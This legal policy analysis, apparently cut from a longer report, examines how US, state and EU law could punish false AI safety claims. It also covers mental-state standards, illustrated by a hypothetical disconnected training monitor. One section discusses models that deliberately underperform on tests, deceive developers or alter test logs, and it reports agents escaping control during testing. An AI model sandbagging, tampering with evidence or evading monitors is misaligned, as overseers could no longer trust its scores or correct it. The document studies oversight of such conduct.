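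The bill would also give officials unequal access to information. The Attorney General, who would bring any case, could see a redacted version of that audit report, while a separate provision would send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. Both could see the verifiers' full assessments and supporting materials on request.

Outside evaluators now work with whatever access companies agree to give:

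- When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.
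- For its study of research acceleration, METR had much wider access, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Even so, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

An evaluator that relies on supplied scores cannot easily tell if one is wrong. But each answer on a written questionnaire has legal value because it is a dated statement that an investigator can compare with the company's records. Redactions matter less to an investigator than to the public, as long as the government can compel the company to produce the originals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and related material.

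Employees may know about a test that appears in no report, or know that someone deleted its results. They can also explain what a manager meant by an ambiguous message. Investigators need to check these accounts, since an employee may have seen only part of the work or may hold a grudge, but a good tip can help them decide which logs to demand. The July bill would create a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The department would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. A manipulated test result is not in itself one of the listed incidents, so the channel is poorly suited to reporting false claims. California's frontier AI law already protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations, mainly those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A federal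 permit law should protect anyone in the company who reports a false statement to the agency, including the engineer who maintains the test software.

The July bill would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but a different result is often weaker evidence of a false claim than people expect. Suppose a developer reported that its model succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts at a hacking task, and the new assessor counts 12 of 50. If the true success rate was the same both times, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. If the results were 60 of 500 and 120 of 500, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the assessor may have used better tools or a later version of the model. A repeat test is strongest as evidence of a false claim if the assessor uses the archived model and the original instructions,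 then compares the result with the original logs. If those logs show 12 successes where the application says 6, they would be nearly enough to prove the claim false without a repeat test.

### When the model deceived its developer

A developer has not lied if it honestly reports a score that its model lowered on purpose. An agency that requires accurate information regardless of fault could still suspend the permit and demand new tests.

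The company's legal position changes when its staff learn that a safety claim is false. But monitoring software might have flagged suspicious transcripts weeks earlier without anyone reading them. Investigators would need to establish when the alerts arrived and who saw them. Whether ignoring the alerts counted as knowledge would then depend on the law on deliberate ignorance.

The July FRONTIER Act counts a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Excluding such evaluations makes sense for routine experiments, since developers would otherwise have to report successful tests as emergencies. But a company might learn from such an experiment that its model had been failing tests on purpose. It might then have no incident to report, even though it could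 no longer trust the scores in its application. The duty to correct should therefore cover anything that casts serious doubt on an earlier result, wherever the company found it.

Developers can check whether a model is deliberately underperforming before they apply for a permit. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. An agency could require both checks, although a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning might pass the first.

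AI systems may also help to produce the evidence. According to Benzinga, Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. If a model also writes the test software or summarises the results, it could introduce a false number that no human invented. The developer should have a named person check the figures in an application against the raw logs before submitting it. The logs should be stored where the model cannot alter them, and the verifier should hold a copy or digital fingerprint. Otherwise, a model that deceived its developer could also have changed the evidence of the deception.

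## Whether existing law already punishes a false safety claim

A developer that deliberately lies to a federal official about a model's safety is probably already committing a felony, even though no law requires it to apply for a permit. Existing law has many more gaps when a developer is only careless, withholds information nobody asked for, or builds the model without telling anyone.

### Lying to a federal official

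The main criminal provision is section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly and wilfully made a materially false statement on a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the case involves terrorism. A court can also fine an individual up to $250,000 and a company up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more.

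Section 1001 can apply even if the speaker is not under oath and has no obligation to speak. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had falsely told the FBI by telephone that someone had kidnapped his wife, and later falsely told the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. Nobody had made him call, but the Supreme Court held that section 1001 applied because each agency had the authority to investigate what he reported.

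This matters for AI because much of what developers tell the federal government is voluntary. CSIS notes that CAISI, the federal testing centre, has agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing models is CAISI's job, so a false benchmark score sent to CAISI would very likely fall within section 1001. The developer might argue that the score was not material, since CAISI cannot stop a release, but the score could plausibly influence a decision by CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, which restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

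Half-truths are harder to prosecute. The Supreme Court's decision in *Thompson* concerned a different statute, which mentions only false statements. Section 1001 also covers "fraudulent" statements and, in a separate clause, concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Prosecutors would argue that this wording covers a deliberately misleading test report. They may be right, but after *Thompson* they could not be sure a court would agree.

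The concealment clause is also limited, because it covers only facts that a person has a legal duty to disclose. David Safavian, a senior official at the General Services Administration, asked the agency's ethics staff whether he could accept a flight on a golfing trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about the agency's property. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned his concealment convictions because no specific rule had required him to disclose this. The court held that a person who starts talking to the government does not have to tell it everything relevant. A developer that volunteers four good test results to CAISI and withholds a bad one is in a similar position. A permit form that asked for every test would create a duty to disclose the bad result too.

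Courts have applied Section 1001 to false statements made to private contractors and state bodies that run federal programmes, not only to federal officials. The statute seems less likely to cover a lie to an auditor whom a developer hired under December's White House accord, because there may be no federal decision that depends on the audit. Under the MONITOR Act, private verifiers would carry out the evaluations for a federal approval, so the link to a federal decision would be much easier to prove.

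Prosecutors can also charge conspiracy to defraud the United States, under section 371 of the same title, but only if two or more people agree on the deception. The maximum sentence is again five years. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court said that "defraud" here includes obstructing a lawful function of government by deceit, even if the government loses no money. Two managers who agree to hide a failed test from CAISI could therefore be guilty as soon as one of them takes a step to carry out the plan. Prosecutors brought this charge against Boeing over what its pilots told the Federal Aviation Administration.

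Tampering with records can bring a much longer sentence. Section 1519 sets a maximum of 20 years for falsifying or destroying a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within an agency's jurisdiction. An engineer who rewrites test logs before CAISI sees them could therefore face a maximum sentence four times as long as the one for an executive who lies about the same test in a meeting.

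Export law already contains some of the wording a permit law would need. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department, whether made directly or through someone else, in an investigation or in connection with export documents. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The rule could apply to a developer that misled the department while negotiating over controls like those of June 2026. But it applies only to export matters, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* points out that export regulations generally do not cover software that its developer has published without restrictions. A company that posted its weights for anyone to download might therefore escape the rule.

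### Why lying to get a permit is not ordinary fraud

Federal mail and wire fraud carry up to 20 years in prison, so prosecutors might prefer them to section 1001. But both fraud offenses require a scheme to obtain money or property. *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) addressed whether a permit counts as property.

Louisiana licensed private companies to run video poker machines. Carl Cleveland, a lawyer, helped his client Fred Goodson get a licence for a truck stop. Their application named Goodson's adult children as the owners. Prosecutors said the two men had hidden their own stakes because their tax and financial problems might have led the state to refuse the licence. A jury convicted both of mail fraud.

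The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a licence is not the state's property before the state issues it, though it may be valuable to the company that then holds it. Louisiana's power to choose who could run poker machines was regulatory, and the lie had not cost the state any money. The justices also worried that the government's theory would turn many false applications into federal fraud, when state and local law normally deals with them.

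An AI agency would be in Louisiana's position, because a developer that lied to get a training permit would frustrate the agency's judgement but take nothing the agency owned. The main exception is probably a lie that deprives the government of money. For example, the waivers in the 2024 CAIP bill might encourage a company to falsely describe its model as a research project to avoid the application fee. The government would then have lost the fee, though that would be an odd basis for punishing a lie about a dangerous model.

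Prosecutors could once get around this problem with the "right to control" theory. Some courts accepted that a person could commit fraud by depriving a victim of information it needed to decide what to do with its assets. Prosecutors used the theory against Louis Ciminelli, whose construction company won a $750 million development project in Buffalo, New York, after he and others secretly shaped the bidding requirements to suit the company. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the theory, again unanimously, because a right to accurate information is not a traditional form of property. A prosecutor therefore cannot get around *Cleveland* by arguing that a developer deprived the agency of its right to make an informed decision.

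*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) left prosecutors broad scope to charge fraud when money does change hands. A painting contractor won work from Pennsylvania's transport department by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along. Although the department got the painting it had paid for, the Court upheld the fraud convictions, because a person who uses a material lie to obtain money can commit wire fraud without meaning to leave the victim poorer.

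So the same false claim could be fraud in a contract bid but not in a permit application. A developer that falsely tells the Defense Department its model has passed a security test, in order to win a contract, is trying to get the department's money, whereas one that tells a permit agency the same thing is trying to get permission. The contract lie could also lead to a civil case under the False Claims Act, which makes a company pay three times the government's loss and applies even if the company was only reckless about the truth. No general federal statute imposes the same liability for a reckless statement made only to get a permit.

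Congress can solve the *Cleveland* problem by making it an offence to lie in a permit application. Unlike fraud, that offence would not depend on what the agency had lost.

### Customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, even when a company did not intend to deceive. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, for allegedly exaggerating how well they detected weapons. One of its scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at school. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

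Evolv paid no fine, which is common because the FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim unless the company has broken an existing rule or order. Consumer law is also hard to apply to a statement that only officials see, such as a confidential report to CAISI, because it misleads no customer. But developers often publish much of the same material, and a false statement in a public model card could support an FTC case even if the private submission could not.

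Securities fraud law works similarly. Besides the rule on share offerings in *Omnicare*, the main antifraud rule forbids telling material falsehoods or half-truths to anyone buying or selling a company's securities. It applies to both listed companies and private companies that raise money. In civil cases, courts of appeals generally accept some forms of recklessness as a sufficient mental state. In criminal cases, the government must prove wilfulness, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison.

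Regulators have already used these powers against false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Those claims were about what the product did, but a false safety claim might matter just as much to investors if the truth would have led the government to block the company's main model.

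However, investors and regulators do not always need the same facts. A small chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic could determine whether an agency grants a permit while barely affecting the expected value of a share. Silence is also often lawful. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over an omission, even of a fact the company had a duty to disclose, unless it makes another statement misleading. Under that rule, a developer that told investors nothing about biological risk would be safer from investor lawsuits than one that reported half its tests.

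### State and European rules on AI

California, New York and Illinois have written rules specifically about false claims by frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match it closely. Illinois followed with a similar law in July.

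New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the prohibitions in all three states as similar.

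This wording is better than section 4(e) of the July FRONTIER Act because it covers misleading statements to anyone, not just those in transparency reports, and does not require the developer to know that the statement is false. It has the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a sincere claim that no careful company would have made is still a violation. However, its subject matter is narrower, because a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot never encourages suicide would have to be challenged in court under some other law.

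The European Union instead penalises misleading answers to regulators. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Its power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026. A separate rule covers misleading replies to national authorities, with fines for most companies of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

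| Law | What it covers | Maximum fine | Effective from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | False or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
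| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the Commission | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

The National Law Review gives California's maximum penalty, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the Illinois fines and the good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois law's effective date.

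Unlike the American maximums, the European one rises with the size of the company. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the 3 percent maximum is €600 million, while New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million. The state totals could grow if courts treated each repetition of a false statement as a new violation. Ten false statements could then bring penalties of up to $28 million in New York ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine). It isn't clear that courts would count this way when a company repeats one claim in several documents.

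The state fines don't apply to small developers. New York forbids every frontier developer to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but its attorney general can seek a penalty only from a large one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, has the same gap. A laboratory with huge spending but little revenue therefore avoids the fines, as it would avoid the July FRONTIER Act's verifier requirement. The New York and Illinois texts also rule out private lawsuits over violations, so only each state's attorney general can sue under them over a false safety claim.

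### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by not following its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The larger case came after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without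 adequate safeguards.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta's suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Both are much older than the frontier AI laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

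No court has ruled on these allegations, but the suit shows that a state can challenge false safety claims, and even unsafe testing, without a permit law. Bonta's deception claim, however, concerns what OpenAI told the public. To win on it, he will probably have to show that OpenAI's promises were definite enough to mislead someone, which is easier for a statement like "we test every model in isolation" than for a general commitment to safety. A permit agency could have asked OpenAI beforehand how it isolated its tests and compared the answer with what happened in July.

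Boone adds that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Those cases also began after the alleged harm.

### Is existing law enough?

There is a reasonable case against creating a new offence, which might add little except more ways to charge the same lie. Section 1001 already makes a deliberate lie to a federal agency a felony, and conspiracy law covers more elaborate deceptions. State law covers misleading statements and some careless ones, and investors and customers have their own remedies. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) does not discuss false statements, but argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models. A government that agreed might prefer to spend its money on hospital and bank regulators and let prosecutors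 handle false safety claims under existing law.

The case that existing law already punishes a false safety claim is strong when a developer measures 35 percent and tells CAISI 20. It is weaker when a developer tells CAISI "about 20" without having looked. Section 1001 requires knowledge and wilfulness, and the False Claims Act's lower standard applies only to claims for government money. The state laws would cover an unreasonable statement about catastrophic risk, but a large company could easily afford their fines. A permit law could add a federal civil penalty for careless answers and let the agency suspend the permit. Suspension would probably worry a developer more than the state fines or the federal penalty.

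Existing law has a bigger gap where developers stay silent. The state laws require some disclosures, but they define a reportable incident narrowly. New York's law counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would usually have nothing to report until someone was hurt. All three states require large developers to send regular summaries of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which a company can satisfy by making no assessment. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers the omission a mistake. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, supports SB 53's approach of letting companies disclose evidence for the government to check, but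 wants California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

Existing law is weakest against a company that builds a powerful model without seeking permission. If the company has made no statement about the model, rules against false statements don't apply. The Institute for Law & AI looked for existing federal powers that could support licensing of hardware, training and release, and concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation. The most useful power it found for tracking training runs came from the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

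New York's law comes closest to filling this gap. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not need state approval. A company that ignores the requirement, or fails to correct false information in the statement, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

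## Negligent, reckless, knowing and wilful conduct

A permit law that created its own offence would have to specify what the accused must have known. The usual starting point in American law is the *Model Penal Code*, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Congress never adopted the Code, but it influenced the provisions on mental states in the 25 states reviewed in *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022).

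Section 2.02 of the Code defines four mental states, in rising order of blame: negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. Proof of a higher state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who must show recklessness can do so by proving knowledge. Strict liability ranks below negligence and requires no particular mental state. Federal criminal law often also requires wilfulness, which usually means that the accused knew the conduct was illegal.

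### One failed safeguard

Suppose a developer's permit requires a monitor that stops training if the model tries to reach the internet. On 3 June a software update disconnects the monitor, and training continues until an inspector notices on 23 June. The law makes it an offence to train a frontier model while a safeguard required by the permit is not working. The managers knew they were training a model, so the case depends on what they knew about the monitor.

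| Mental state | What the managers knew | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing, although they checked the monitor properly | Training continued while the monitor was off |
| Negligence | Nothing, because they had skipped the weekly checks | They should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it was off, and missing that risk was a gross departure from reasonable care |
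| Recklessness | An engineer's memo said the monitor might be off, and they set it aside | They consciously disregarded such a risk, and doing so was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act |
| Knowledge | A test had shown that the monitor was off | They were aware that it was off |
| Wilfulness | The test result, and their lawyer's advice that continuing was illegal | They knew that it was off and that continuing was unlawful |

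The Code generally reserves strict liability for "violations", minor offences that carry no prison sentence. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* likewise requires at least negligence for a misdemeanour or felony. Under strict liability, the government doesn't have to prove what anyone knew, but an unlucky company is treated the same as a careless one.

Negligence is harder to prove under the Code than in an ordinary civil lawsuit, because the lapse must be gross. Missing one weekly check probably wouldn't qualify, while missing every check for six months might. The prosecutor doesn't have to show what the managers were thinking and would mostly rely on evidence of how a reasonable company checks its monitors.

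To prove recklessness, the prosecutor has to show that a manager read and understood the memo. The memo's content also matters. Suppose the monitor averages three harmless alerts a week, at random times, and the engineer wrote that it had recorded none in the week since the update. A working monitor would record no alerts in about one week in 20 (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). The memo therefore described a serious risk but did not establish that the monitor had failed.

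Knowledge is simpler to define, but how much it covers depends heavily on the wording of the offence. Under the Code, the accused must have been aware of any existing fact the offence specifies, such as a disconnected monitor. If the offence also requires a result, the accused must have been aware that the result was practically certain. Hardly any manager would think it practically certain that an unmonitored model would escape and hurt someone. An offence of knowingly causing a catastrophe would therefore almost never apply, even to managers who had switched the monitor off themselves.

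Purpose, the Code's highest mental state, adds little in this example because, for an existing fact, it requires only that the accused was aware of the fact, or believed or hoped that it existed. Purpose would matter more if the offence were disabling a safeguard in order to deceive the agency.

Wilfulness is the least settled of these terms. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court said that in criminal law it usually requires knowledge that the conduct was unlawful, and under some highly technical statutes an intent to violate a known legal duty. In civil law, wilful violations generally include reckless ones. The Model Penal Code treats a knowing act as wilful unless the law shows a purpose to require more. If a permit law used the word without defining it, a court might have to decide whether managers who knew about the monitor but had never read the permit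 had committed the offence.

### When a risk is obvious but nobody noticed it

The difference between criminal negligence and criminal recklessness is awareness of the risk. Suppose the engineer's memo reached a manager's inbox and she never opened it. She did not consciously disregard its warning, because she had not seen it, but she may have been negligent, particularly if her job was to read such memos.

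The same unread memo might support a civil penalty for recklessness but not a criminal conviction. As the Supreme Court explained in *Safeco*, civil recklessness traditionally covers a high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known", whereas criminal recklessness requires actual awareness. A permit law that uses "reckless" in both its civil and criminal provisions should specify whether the word has the same meaning in each.

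Prosecutors can prove awareness without a confession, for example by showing that the manager replied to the memo, discussed it at a meeting or asked what a pause would cost. The proof is often harder because several people each know some of the facts.

### Deliberate blindness

Managers can also suspect a fact and arrange not to confirm it. In the leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), SEB had patented a new deep fryer design. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to supply fryers for sale in the United States. It bought an SEB fryer that had no American patent markings because it was made for a foreign market, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

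The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known that its customers would infringe a patent. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk. The justices thought that too weak, partly because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowing, according to a summary on Mondaq. The case was civil, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the same test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

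A developer could behave much as Pentalpha did by hiring an outside expert to certify its monitor without showing the expert the log of the monitor's silent weeks. A manager who thinks the monitor has probably failed and cancels Friday's test for that reason would also meet both requirements, but one who never gets round to ordering a test probably would not.

Other definitions are broader. Suppose the monitor stays silent for a second week. A working monitor would do this only about one time in 400 (e^−6 ≈ 0.0025), so unless failures are extremely rare, the manager should conclude that it is off. She does, but she asks no questions and cancels no tests. Under the Model Penal Code, she knows the monitor is off, because she is aware of a high probability that it is and doesn't believe it is on. Under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, deliberate ignorance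 covers a person who is aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoids checking it. If she certified to the agency that the monitor worked, a permit law with that definition would probably cover her. *Global-Tech* might not, since she took no deliberate action. Congress could remove the doubt by defining "knowingly" in the permit law.

### Unclear permit conditions

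Sometimes managers know all the facts but disagree with the agency about what the permit requires. Suppose the permit requires a "working" monitor, and the monitor detects problems but can no longer halt the run. The managers say they thought detection was enough. Three Supreme Court cases differ on how much that belief matters.

*Safeco* concerned a law that requires an insurer to notify a customer when it increases a charge because of a credit report. Safeco did not notify new customers because it thought an insurer could not "increase" a price that someone had never paid. The justices disagreed with this reading but held that Safeco had not been reckless. The reading had some basis in the text, a trial judge had accepted it, and neither an appeals court nor the Federal Trade Commission had given authoritative guidance against it. In a footnote, the Court added that when the rule and the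 guidance allow more than one reasonable reading, a company that follows one of them is not a reckless or knowing violator, even if it acts in bad faith.

Under that footnote, a developer's managers could believe they were breaking the permit, keep training, and later have their lawyers defend them with a reading that nobody at the company had held at the time.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the justices unanimously refused to extend this protection to the False Claims Act. Pharmacies had to tell government health programmes their "usual and customary" prices. According to the people suing, Safeway charged $10 in 94 percent of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, yet reported prices as high as $108. The pharmacies argued that the phrase was ambiguous. The Court held that the test was what they actually believed when they submitted the claims,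 and left the lower courts to decide what that was.

The opinion compares the pharmacies to a driver who passes a sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". If a police officer has already told him that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, he can hardly defend driving at 80 by saying that someone else might have read the sign differently. Four days after the decision, the United States used it against the insurer Cigna in a *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023). Cigna had argued that the rules on its claims were ambiguous.

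The third case is the most relevant to permits. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors had received sentences of more than 20 years for prescribing drugs such as opioids. Federal law forbids knowingly or intentionally dispensing these drugs "except as authorized", and a prescription is authorised only if the doctor writes it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The government argued that a doctor had to make an objectively reasonable effort to comply. The Supreme Court rejected that standard and held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorisation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorised.

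Several of its reasons would also apply to an AI permit. Prescribing is normally lawful and useful, and becomes wrong when it is unauthorised. Training a model is normally lawful too. The rule on prescriptions was also vague, so severe penalties could deter doctors from giving acceptable treatment. A permit condition such as "adequate security" is at least as vague as "legitimate medical purpose".

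A court might therefore require prosecutors to prove that the developer knew it lacked permission, even if the permit law said only "knowingly". "Knowingly" would then mean nearly the same as "wilfully". The managers in the table above, who knew that the monitor was off but sincerely thought the permit allowed a week for repairs, might escape conviction for a knowing violation. If Congress wants such managers to be convicted, it should state expressly that prosecutors need not prove knowledge of the permit's terms. A court would probably accept this more readily if the penalty were small.

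The government warned in *Ruan* that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric views about what they could prescribe, but the Supreme Court was unpersuaded. Robbins and Ranzenhofer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023), written for one of the doctors, Xiulu Ruan, and his co-defendant John Couch, quotes the Court's statement that prosecutors may still use objective criteria as circumstantial evidence of what a doctor knew. A developer who claimed to believe that a disconnected monitor was "working" would have trouble convincing a jury. On remand, the appeals court in Ruan's case ordered new trials for him and Couch on the main drug charges but upheld their other convictions, including those for conspiracy.

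Suppose three managers keep training after the monitor loses its power to halt the run, and a court later decides that the permit required that power. The three approaches give different results for these managers.

| What the manager believed at the time | *Safeco* | *SuperValu* | *Ruan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection was enough, which was a reasonable reading | Not reckless | Not knowing | Not guilty |
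| Detection was enough, which was an unreasonable reading | Possibly reckless | Not knowing, unless aware of a substantial risk of being wrong | Not guilty if the belief was sincere |
| Detection was not enough, though others could reasonably have disagreed | Not reckless | Knowing | Guilty |

*SuperValu* seems the best model for false statements to a permit agency, because it protects honest mistakes without protecting readings that lawyers invent afterwards. The agency can also reduce disputes over interpretation by answering developers' questions in writing. The Model Penal Code gives a defence to people who reasonably rely on an official interpretation that turns out to be wrong, though they must prove that they did. A written answer would also help prosecutors if the developer ignored it. In *SuperValu*, both pharmacy companies had received a notice in 2006 that the disputed phrase referred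 to discounted prices.

### When experts disagree about the risk

Recklessness requires a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, and experts disagree about many of the important risks of frontier AI. The Model Penal Code sets no minimum probability. Under the Code, a jury considers the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the accused. A terrible accident can therefore be a substantial risk even if it is very unlikely, and taking a larger chance can be justified if it serves an important purpose.

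Suppose pausing for a day to check the monitor would cost $1 million, and an escape could cause $5 billion in damage. On average, the pause pays for itself if it removes more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of an escape. One respected expert puts that chance at 1 in 1,000, for an expected damage of $5 million, while another puts it at 1 in 100,000, for an expected damage of $50,000. Continuing looks unjustifiable on the first estimate but sensible on the second, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them. Criminal law also requires a gross departure from acceptable conduct, so a risk slightly above the break-even point should not be enough.

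Prosecutors would find it easier to prove what the manager believed. If she had written that the chance of an escape was "maybe 1 percent", her lawyers could still call an expert to testify that the true risk was far lower, which might persuade the jury that the risk was not substantial. But that testimony would not show that she had believed the risk was lower. She would have a much better defence if she had relied on the expert's opinion before deciding, provided she had given the expert the memo.

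A legislature can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing a different risk for the jury to consider. In the example, the offence is training without a working safeguard, so the relevant risk is that the monitor was off. Engineers can usually agree on whether it was off, even if they disagree about what an unmonitored model would do. The agency already decided that the monitor was necessary when it wrote the permit. The agency therefore has to settle the scientific disagreement itself, and it may choose badly. But a developer that thinks the monitor is pointless can ask the agency to change the permit before it trains.

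An offence of recklessly endangering the public would depend much more on disputed forecasts. A charge would be strongest against a developer that went ahead despite its own high estimate of the danger, and weakest where its managers had good reasons to believe the more reassuring experts.

Industry custom is relevant but does not automatically excuse a company. The classic American example is *T.J. Hooper*, a civil case decided in 1932. Barges carrying coal had sunk in a gale off New Jersey in 1928 after tugboats without working radios missed the storm warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tug owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution.

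The same reasoning should apply even more to frontier AI, where a handful of companies set the custom. If following custom were a complete defence, they could reduce their duties by all neglecting the same check. Custom is relevant to awareness, since a manager who knows that every competitor checks its monitor once a month may honestly think that monthly checks are enough. That belief helps her much less once she has read a memo saying that her own monitor may be off, and hardly at all if the permit requires weekly checks.

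Industry custom can also help the prosecution. If every competitor halted training when its monitor stopped reporting, a company that kept training would have trouble presenting its choice as an ordinary business decision.

### Does punishing knowledge reward not testing?

A law that punishes only knowing violations gives developers a reason not to look for faults. If a company tests its monitor and finds a fault, it must stop or commit an offence, but if it had never run the test, it could have carried on without committing one.

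The incentive can be large. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the monitor has a fault, a test costs $100,000, and repairing a fault would cost $10 million, including lost training time. The expected cost of testing is:

$0.1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $2.1 million

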